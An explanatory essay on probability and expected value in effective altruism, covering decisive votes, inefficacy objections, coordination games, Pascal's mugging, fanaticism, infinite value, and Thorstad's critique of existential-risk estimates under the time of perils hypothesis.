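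A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate the chance that each state would be necessary for victory and, if it was, the chance of a tie there. Multiplying the two gave a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, compared with an average of 1 in 60 million for all American voters. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, even a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election is worth $3,000 to the country.

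Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* uses simulations by the forecaster Nate Silver. In these, an extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the election by about two percentage points. One extra vote for her there therefore raised it by 0.02 ÷ 68,000, or about 1 in 3.4 million.

Fewer than 100,000 votes decided several recent elections, but Neyman wanted to correct people who inferred from this that one more swing-state vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of mattering. Those votes had to be in the right states, and nobody knew beforehand which states those were. In 2016 one leading forecast rated votes in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire as the most valuable, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the result.

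### When the threshold is known and far away

Philosophers have used similar reasoning to argue against eating chicken. Suppose farms cut production only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then raise 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so they spare 25 birds a year in expectation, as many as they would have eaten.

Budolfson (2018) objects with a T-shirt example in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By the reasoning about chickens, each purchase has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt in expectation. The true expected number is close to zero, because sales never come near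 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion.

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains resemble Richard's basement because waste at every stage absorbs small changes in demand. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt case but deny that shoppers are usually in that position. They imagine someone who is 95% sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens in a year, a range of 40 million. An extra million purchases would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds, according to an estimate of how production responds to demand. Even if production moves in jumps, the shopper has little idea where the total will fall relative to those jumps. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that one purchase adds at least 0.68 chickens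 in expectation.

Waste by itself doesn't change this. A shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell throws many away, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales. The important comparison is between how uncertain a person is about everyone else's behaviour and how far away the nearest threshold is.

People can easily be too confident about that distance. One model of a presidential election gave a voter a 1 in 10^2,659 chance of being decisive. It assumed that each voter independently had a fixed chance of choosing one candidate, such as exactly 50.5%, which makes a tie in a large electorate practically impossible. In *Casting the decisive vote*, Ord assumes only that a forecast of the vote share has a single peak. If there are n other voters and the underdog has a probability p of winning, the chance of casting the decisive vote is then at least 2p/n.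 This is 1/n when p is 50% and 1/(5n) when p is 10%. Ord points out that in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote.

Sometimes the threshold really is out of reach, and then the B/N formula gives the wrong answer while marginal reasoning, done properly, gives the right one. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a related argument that the best reasons for thinking one person's effort is futile are usually also reasons for the whole group not to bother.

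### When other people react

The B/N formula also assumes that your contribution won't change what anyone else does, which donors often can't assume. Budolfson and Spears write the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three factors: the good done per unit of the charity's activity, the extra activity per dollar of budget, and the extra budget per dollar donated. Suppose a billionaire tops up a charity's budget to a fixed amount every year. Your $100 then saves the billionaire $100, so the last factor is zero and the donation does no good through that charity, however effective its work. Budolfson and Spears call this a "hidden zero".

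In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes a case in which Alice and Bob can each support either a campaign for systemic change or a conventional charity. The campaign does 2 units of good if both support it and nothing otherwise. The charity does 0.6 units with one supporter and 1 unit with two. If Alice is sure that Bob will choose the charity, she should choose it too, and together they do half as much good as they could.

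But Alice doesn't need to be sure that Bob will choose the campaign to choose it herself. If he chooses it with probability p, her choosing it too produces 2p + 0.6(1 − p) units in expectation, while her choosing the charity produces 0.6p + (1 − p). The campaign is better whenever p is above 2/9, or about 22%. She can also talk to him. The philosopher Alexander Dietz had suggested that such games refute the basic principle of doing the most good. Broi thinks they don't, because people who want to do good have every reason to coordinate when it helps.

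### Picking the low-hanging fruit first

Broi's own criticism is of the method effective altruists use to choose causes. They commonly assume that returns to a cause diminish as more money goes into it, so they favour neglected causes and the cheapest opportunities within them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, compared this to prospecting for gold, where the first people to arrive can pick nuggets off the ground and later ones have to work harder. Broi replies that there may also be a large seam deep underground, worth more than all the nuggets but reachable only if everyone digs.

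Anyone who always takes the best small opportunities first has no reason to save money for a larger effort, and little reason to coordinate with others except to avoid crowding. They may also make the larger effort harder. For example, when a charity provides a service that a government should provide, the poor people best able to lobby for it may turn to the charity instead, which weakens the movement that could have produced a lasting solution.

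Broi claims only that effective altruists might overlook such an opportunity if one existed, and admits that clear examples are hard to find. A law either passes or fails, but because campaigners rarely know how much effort it needs, the expected return on each extra dollar may still fall steadily. Shulman (2019) adds in *Some personal thoughts on EA and systemic change* that effective altruists have repeatedly evaluated elections and policy campaigns, and thinks the most efficient political spending does better than GiveWell's top charities. Even when larger sums achieve more per dollar, a small donor can benefit by entering a lottery with other donors, exchanging $1,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance to direct $1 million.

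These replies are strong for money, which donors can pool or gamble, but weaker for a government's consent to a treaty, because a government can't enter its one signature in a lottery for a chance at twenty.

### Economism and complex systems

Some critics see this as part of a wider habit they call economism, the over-extension of ideas from neoclassical economics. They object to judging actions by their individual effects, to the ideal of optimising everything, and to trust in simple formal models of complex systems. An intervention in a complex system can change the system on which the estimate of its effects was based. A campaign against a social norm does this on purpose, because each family that refuses to follow the norm changes what the next family expects.

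The mathematical part of this criticism concerns gambles that compound. Suppose a coin flip either raises your wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a person who keeps betting everything will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. All the expected gain goes to a shrinking group of very lucky players. Critics conclude that a rule for a single choice is unsuitable for a person or civilisation that makes many choices in sequence.

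The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory, because someone whose utility grows with the logarithm of wealth would refuse the bet. Lives saved by separate projects also don't compound the way wealth does. Extinction is the one loss that no later win can reverse, so the argument strengthens the case for preventing it. The argument counts mainly against risking what humanity has for a small chance of an extremely good future.

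### Forecasts disguised as margins

Every marginal estimate starts from a baseline of what other people are doing. Elmore (2025), in *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, complains that effective altruists have started using predictions as this baseline. Elmore, who defends the campaign to pause AI development, often hears people treat particular futures as inevitable and then look for the best action within them. Elmore writes that "calling this margin thinking is just false" because it is speculation.

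Elmore also objects to using "marginal" to mean the best action anyone could take. Good advice for the next person goes out of date as others follow it or conditions change. Elmore gives the example of keeping quiet about AI safety while rising through government, which may have seemed sensible six years earlier but makes less sense now that the public knows about the issue.

Forecasts are unavoidable, as Elmore accepts, and even the value of a vote depends on how other people will vote. The mistake is to treat an unlikely outcome as impossible. This does the most damage when the forecasters can also influence the outcome.

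### A halt that needs nearly everyone

An agreement to halt a dangerous technology might work only if at least 19 of the 20 parties able to build it join. After 15 had joined, the danger would be as great as before, so a myopic marginalist would conclude that the effort so far had achieved nothing. The early signatures might even have increased the danger, if the most careful developers were the first to stop.

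Because everyone here knows the threshold, each party's chance of making the difference depends on what the others do. A party's decision to join matters only if exactly 18 of the other 19 join. If each of them joins independently with probability q, the chance of this is 19 × q^18 × (1 − q), rather than the 1 in 20 that the B/N formula would give.

| Chance that each other party joins (q) | Chance that one party makes the difference |
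|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 29% |
| Completely unknown | 5% |

In the last row, every value of q is equally likely. Each number of other joiners from 0 to 19 is then equally likely too, which gives the same 1 in 20 as the formula.

Winning over one party is worth nearly 8,000 times as much when q is 90% as when it is 50%, with the same danger and threshold. A campaigner who says the others will never agree is assuming that q is no higher than in the top row, and on that assumption is right to work on something else. If most potential campaigners reason this way, q stays low and their forecast comes true. Elmore's complaint is most persuasive here. Still, choosing 90% out of hope would be just as arbitrary, and could draw people away from work that would help even without an agreement.

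The parties will also react to one another. If q starts at 70% and stays there, one more party's joining raises the chance of a halt by 0.9 percentage points. If its example raises q to 80%, the gain is 8.2 points. If the others relax and q falls to 65%, the gain is only 0.2 points. So a party's influence on the others can matter more than the one it adds to the count.

This makes the design of the agreement important. A clause that lets everyone continue until 19 parties have signed would protect early signers from falling behind. Similarly, in laboratory work on social norms that Côté and Steuwer cite, change came faster when polls made people's wish for it public and when first movers received compensation. A campaigner might therefore achieve more by getting all 20 governments to state publicly what they would accept than by securing any one signature.

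## What happens when tiny probabilities meet enormous stakes?

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion lives saved per $100 comes from multiplying a one-in-a-trillion change in risk by 10^24 future people. The same multiplication can produce equally large figures from far smaller probabilities if the number of lives is proportionally larger, and some of the results are very hard to accept.

### Pascal's mugging

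In a scenario Yudkowsky invented in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, somewhere out of sight, unless you hand over five dollars. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but suppose you think there is a 10^-100 chance that the threat is real, and the number is 3^^^3, the tower of exponents from the dust-speck question. Dividing 3^^^3 by 10^100 makes no noticeable difference to it, so paying the stranger saves far more lives in expectation than giving the money to any charity could.

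Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that any chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs every worldly reward. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the problem is separate from the known paradoxes of infinity because, unlike Pascal's wager, it involves no infinite quantities. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* retells it as a dialogue in which the mugger assures Pascal that "my powers are strictly finite" and leaves with Pascal's wallet.

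An obvious response is to give bigger threats lower probabilities, but Yudkowsky worried that the standard formal version of Occam's razor doesn't lower them fast enough. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. But adding one arrow to 3^^3, which is about 7.6 trillion, produces the far larger number 3^^^3, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

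Arguing that paying might just as easily cause the deaths doesn't help much either. The chance that paying causes the deaths would have to almost exactly equal the chance that it prevents them, because with 3^^^3 lives at stake, even a difference of 10^-1000 determines whether to pay. Yudkowsky admitted in *Pascal's Mugging* that he had no satisfactory solution.

### The St Petersburg game and the doubling bet

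The St Petersburg game is a much older puzzle. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip you win 2 units of value, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although half of all players win only 2 units and about 1 in 500 wins more than 1,000. The game is therefore worth more than any prize it can pay. If you have just played one round, you should always be willing to give up your winnings for a fresh round, whatever you won, even though the two rounds were equally good before you started.

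The philosopher Thomas Hurka's version is closer to existential risk. As *Getting on a different train* describes it, pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling the total value in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value will keep pressing it.

| Presses | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
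|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After 20 presses, expected value is up by about 49%, but the chance that anything survives is about 1.4 in a million. There is no best place to stop, because one more press always raises expected value. But never stopping is the worst plan, because it is certain to destroy everything.

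Bostrom's Maxipok rule rules out even the first press, because pressing cuts the chance of an OK outcome to 51% and the rule doesn't count making the future twice as good as a benefit. Maximising expected value, by contrast, can mean taking an enormous existential risk.

### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Fanaticism is the view that any certain good is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. More exactly, for any probability p above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because V only has to be larger than v/p. A 10^-100 chance of saving more than 10^109 lives would then be better than certainly saving a billion.

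Fanaticism differs slightly from the claim Yudkowsky accepted in replying to Gowder, that however much worse A is than B, some tiny chance of A is preferable to B for certain. In that claim the outcomes are fixed and the probability shrinks, while in fanaticism the probability is fixed and the prize grows, so a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less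 than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

The general argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a slight fall in the probability of a prize can always be made up for by a large enough increase in its size.
2. Then there is a chain of gambles, each better than the one before, that starts with a certain prize and reaches any probability above zero in a finite number of steps.
3. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble in the chain is better than the certain prize, which is what fanaticism says.

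Every theory must therefore accept fanaticism, deny the supposition in step 1, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option recklessness and the second timidity. The third exposes a person to the money pump that cost the professor $60. The argument does not depend on the premise that people should maximise expected value.

People usually choose timidity, either by capping how much utility an outcome can have or by ignoring very small probabilities. To illustrate a problem with timidity, Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An upgraded machine saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next upgrade saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each upgrade almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer, so each seems clearly worth having.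 After 1,000 upgrades, the machine saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. If every upgrade is worth having, a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who accepts a timid theory has to reject some judgement of this kind.

Timid theories also make choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit and enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty might have only trivial value.

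Fanaticism has its own problems. A fanatic can construct something like the St Petersburg game without using expected value. They start with any prize, then choose a second so large that a one-half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on forever. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than every prize it could yield, so the fanatic must give up the very plausible principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other.

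A person who is uncertain which moral theory is right can still have fanatical preferences. If they rank options by a weighted sum of the utilities that different theories assign, and even one theory with a positive weight has no upper limit, then the sum has no upper limit either and their preferences are fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas mention that someone who follows only the theory they find most likely avoids this result.

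### A defence of fanaticism and the answers to it

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the fanatical conclusion because the alternatives seem worse. People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. The feeling that a one-in-a-billion chance is no different from zero may be the same mistake.

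Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must treat similar choices inconsistently. Suppose you would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now replace the certain life with a minute of pain relief. If a one-in-a-billion chance of some huge benefit is better than the minute, then multiplying the value of every outcome by the same large enough number reverses your choice, although the two choices have the same structure. If no such chance is better, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that the slightest benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one.

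Wilkinson's last argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of Bronze Age India, about which historians know little. If what matters is the total value of everything that ever happens, uncertainty about how good life was there adds to your uncertainty about the total. Under stochastic dominance, a principle few decision theorists dispute, an option is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Wilkinson shows that, by this principle, adding the same uncertainty to both options can make a long shot better than a sure thing, provided the uncertainty includes large enough chances of extremely good and bad totals. Yet someone who rejects fanaticism also knows that after years of research they would judge the long shot no better than the sure thing, whatever they found out. It seems absurd to prefer the long shot today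 while knowing this.

The main answer comes from Russell (2021), who shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the principle behind this argument refutes fanaticism. The principle is that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games, one with slightly larger prizes. That game is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever it pays is finite, so once you learn the amount, you would rather have the other game. A fanatic has to accept that such games are possible, and so has to give up the principle.

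Russell raises a similar problem for the claim that distant events beyond our influence should never affect a choice. Let W be a St Petersburg game played for happy lives, and let X and Y be games with the same chances but one life fewer in each prize. W is better than X and better than Y. If distant events don't matter, then W here together with W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here together with Y there. But an extra coin can link the games as follows, where w is the number of lives that W produces:

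| Extra coin | X produces | Y produces | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

When linked, X and Y each still produce 1 life half the time, 3 lives a quarter of the time, and so on. But together they always produce 2w lives, as many as two copies of W. The principle therefore implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the two options are equally good.

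Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any position on fanaticism, and every consistent one looks strange. Weaker versions of the same principles, limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, can still support it. So a defender of work on existential risk can adopt fanaticism, but can't call critics irrational merely for refusing it.

Some people would rather not choose among these theories. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) treats the trilemma as a sign that formal decision theory is a tool that stops working at huge values. *Getting on a different train* discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's similar view that utilitarian calculation works for questions such as rent control and tariffs but not for the whole of nature or for infinite ethics. This is sensible advice about a thought experiment with 10^50,000 years of life, but anyone who follows it still has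 to decide whether 10^24 future people is already too many. Knowing that the tool fails also doesn't show a donor what to do instead.

### Infinite value

If fanaticism is true for finite prizes, then any chance of an infinite prize, however small, is better than any finite prize for certain. Compare 100 happy years for certain with a tiny chance, p, of living happily forever. Fanaticism implies that there is some finite number of happy years such that a chance p of living that long is better than the certain 100. Living happily forever is better still, so a chance p of that is also better than the 100 years.

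Multiplying probabilities by stakes stops giving useful answers when the stakes are infinite. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so a 50% chance and a 10^-100 chance of infinite value have the same expected value. If every available action has some chance of leading to infinite value, all the actions tie. The natural tiebreaker is to prefer the action most likely to lead to infinite value, but under that rule, raising the probability by 10^-100 outweighs a billion deaths.

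Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between two charitable uses of $2,000. You can buy bed nets that will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that if the universe had the right structure, a computer that hibernated between calculations could run forever on a finite amount of energy. With such a computer, a civilisation could create infinitely many happy digital lives. The universe probably doesn't have the right structure, but the argument works as long as the probability that it does is above zero.

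Transhumanist assumptions make that probability hard to dismiss. Someone who follows Bostrom in giving a 1% chance to 10^52 digital lives already accepts a real chance that computers can host conscious minds and that a civilisation will create such minds on a cosmic scale. The remaining obstacle is physical, and current physics is too uncertain to justify a probability of exactly zero.

The hypothesis that our world is a computer simulation weakens even that obstacle. If it is true, the number of stars and the amount of energy we observe may not be evidence of the resources outside the simulation. A mugger who claims to come from outside can therefore promise almost anything. In a later post, Yudkowsky gives the mugger the powers of a "Matrix Lord".

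One can reasonably argue that none of this matters much in practice, because if infinite value is achievable at all, a large and flourishing future civilisation is probably in the best position to achieve it. Beckstead and Thomas therefore think that what is best for finite reasons may overlap a lot with what is best overall. But the reasons would still change in odd ways. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. It would also no longer matter whether the finite future holds 10^14 or 10^24 people, although Greaves and MacAskill's ranking of causes depends on that figure.

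The overlap could also end. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to create a wonderful but finite utopia or to keep researching ways to get infinite value. A civilisation obsessed with infinity would devote nearly all its resources to the research, even as it grew more certain that the research would fail.

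### Can averages guide a single gamble?

Many people's first objection to these arguments is that averages matter only over many trials. Saving one life for certain and taking a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 have the same expected value, and over millions of repetitions they would save about the same number of lives. But someone who takes the gamble once will almost certainly save nobody. Humanity has only one future, so it can't make up for a bad result later. The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a related argument about individuals, who live only once and not long enough to expect extreme long shots to succeed.

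Defenders reply with the example of life insurance. A healthy 30-year-old may have less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, but it can be sensible to buy a policy to protect their family. This is true even though each customer can die only once and so can't rely on averages the way an insurer with millions of customers can. So a gamble happening only once isn't a good reason to ignore a small probability.

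The insurance example does not show that people should simply maximise the expected number of lives saved, though. Suppose the chance of death is 0.1% and a policy that pays $500,000 costs $600. The average payout is $500, so the customer loses $100 on average. Buying the policy still makes sense because the money would be worth much more to the family after a death. This is caution about disasters, which supports spending something to prevent extinction but also supports refusing to press Hurka's button.

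A life insurer pays whenever a customer dies, while a project to prevent extinction may not work when humanity needs it. If an insurer paid only one valid claim in a hundred, the average payout on the same policy would be $5, and few people would pay $600 for it.

A better reply is that people can make many attempts to reduce existential risk. If 1,000 projects each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. But if the projects all rely on the same mistaken theory of how a catastrophe would happen, they will all fail.

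Wilkinson gives a similar reply to Monton, arguing that the world's value depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots can pay off across all of them even if they don't in one person's life. This is reasonable for chances like one in a million, but not for a chance of 10^-100, at least on Earth. If eight billion people each took such a gamble every second for a billion years, the chance that even one of them succeeded would be less than 10^-73. For chances this small, Wilkinson's reply depends on the further suggestion that the universe contains infinitely many people making such choices.

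### Yudkowsky's position and one person's share

Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging as an example of bad reasoning, and he rejects arguments for work on existential risk that rely on tiny probabilities of huge benefits. He thinks an argument that works however small the probability makes people insensitive to evidence. He also thinks better options should be available, and that a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the future should get money before one with a one-in-a-million chance. He thinks artificial intelligence has a large probability of causing a very bad outcome, so the case for reducing that danger doesn't need a Pascalian argument.

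To answer the mugging itself, Yudkowsky took up the economist Robin Hanson's idea of penalizing claims of vast influence. If one person's decision affects N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so your prior probability of being that person should be about 1/N. The number of lives then cancels out (N × 1/N = 1), and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Refusing to pay still requires ordinary doubts about the mugger's honesty, because saving even one life in expectation for five dollars would be far better value than bed nets.

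But a strong enough penalty makes evidence useless. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for $5, then makes a giant silhouette appear with a snap of the fingers. Someone who began with a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100) should apparently still believe the offer is bogus. Overcoming those odds takes about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, each doubling the odds, and human senses take in only a few million bits a second.

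The same penalty applies to the claim that people alive now can determine whether 10^50 others ever exist. It sets the odds against that claim at 10^50 to 1, but evidence would need to double the odds in its favour only about 166 times to make them even. That is a lot to ask of an argument, but not impossible, especially since there is good evidence that humanity has not yet settled space. So the penalty can block the mugger's argument without automatically ruling out a large influence on the future.

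It is still unclear how much this helps a single donor, whose chance of making the difference is tiny even if the risk is large. Yudkowsky answers that this is true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails. Suppose a research field has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and 10,000 people contribute equally. Each person's share of that chance is one in a million. If they all ignored chances that small, nobody would do the work, and the 1% chance would be lost. A small share of a reasonable chance is like a vote in a close election, and it differs greatly from the mugger's offer.

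This defence requires the whole effort to have a reasonable chance of success, and a large risk doesn't guarantee that. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even spending a billion dollars has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

One way to test whether an argument is Pascalian is to remove the astronomical numbers and count only the eight billion people alive today. The table does this while keeping the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and compares the result with the 0.025 lives saved per $100 spent on bed nets.

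| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Present lives saved per $100 | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | About a third as many |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3 times as many |
| 10% | 0.8 | 32 times as many |

If the risk is as high as 10%, the donation is better than bed nets even when only people alive today count, and Yudkowsky's defence works for the individual donor as well. But the comparison depends just as much on how far the money reduces the risk. If $1 billion removed only 0.001% of a 10% risk, $100 would save 0.0008 present lives, and bed nets would save about 30 times as many. Anyone who still preferred AI safety would then need the huge future population to make up for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of making a difference.

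## Do the huge numbers survive closer modelling?

A huge future population can make up for a tiny chance of affecting it only if humanity is likely to last long enough for those people to live. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise expected value and that a world with more happy lives is better. He objects that preventing one catastrophe does nothing to stop the next.

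### The same risk in every century

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a simple model that Ord had proposed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is then (1 − r)^2, the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)^3, and so on. The expected value of the future is

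v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth v, the whole future is worth 0.8v ÷ 0.2 = 4v, or only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v and then faces the same future as before, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

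f × r × v/r = f × v.

If every century has the same value, v, and the same existential risk, then halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk gives humanity an extra 10% chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk gives it an extra 1% chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains equal half the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v.

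This is a problem for the argument that existential risk deserves priority because the risk is so high. In the model, cutting the risk by a given proportion is no more valuable when the risk is higher, and cutting it by a fixed amount is less valuable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%. If the risk is 20%, the same cut is worth only 0.005v, because a civilisation that escapes one catastrophe will probably soon face another.

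The gain can still be large by the standards of ordinary charity. Suppose a century holds 10 billion lives and $1 billion removes 1% of all the existential risk in it. That saves 100 million lives, or 10 per $100, 400 times as many as bed nets save. If the same money removes only 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI, while the total risk is 20%, it saves 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice as many as nets save, but far below Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI of a trillion lives per $100. Under the simple model, there is therefore still a reasonable case for some work on existential risk.

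### What would make the gain astronomical again

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, compared with 100 times if growth is quadratic and 1,000 times if it is cubic. A civilisation would get roughly cubic growth by settling space in every direction at a constant speed. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of this century's value.

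| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth in value helps in every case, but it helps most when the risk is already low. Lowering the risk in all future centuries also does surprisingly little. If the risk is 20% per century and value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century adds five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45v.

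The assumption that does most to restore the huge numbers is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later value of a safe world is S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

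The first part is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of the safe world. The next table gives the gain from reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%, again in multiples of v. Its last row extends Thorstad's figures to a one-in-a-million risk.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
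|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 290 |

The gain is large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after this weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other will be safe after a year but has almost no chance of living that long, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

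### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser as it matures, becoming more patient and united. *High risk, low reward* replies that greater unity could have only a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care equally about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, but the hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a factor of thousands.

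Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In the model, this can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts two of its assumptions. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high are worried about new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also describes a society that allocates resources optimally, whereas in reality each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

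Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

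Thorstad leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent that can manage every other risk. He says a paper is too short to settle the questions this raises. This is a large omission because defenders of the hypothesis rely heavily on this possibility. Their best reason for expecting a long future is therefore itself a transhumanist scenario.

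### Recalculating the published estimates

In the paper on three mistakes, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to other people's published figures. Bostrom's first example was a cut of 10^-8 in the total risk over a billion years, which is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's paper has 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. If this century's risk is 10%, the next 100,000 centuries would have to be free of risk just to bring the average down to one in a million. People today have few ways of making later generations so careful.

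Bostrom's calculation works if humanity will be safe after this century, because removing 10^-8 of risk now would then add nearly 10^-8 to the chance that humanity survives the whole billion years. The example therefore relies on the time of perils hypothesis without mentioning it.

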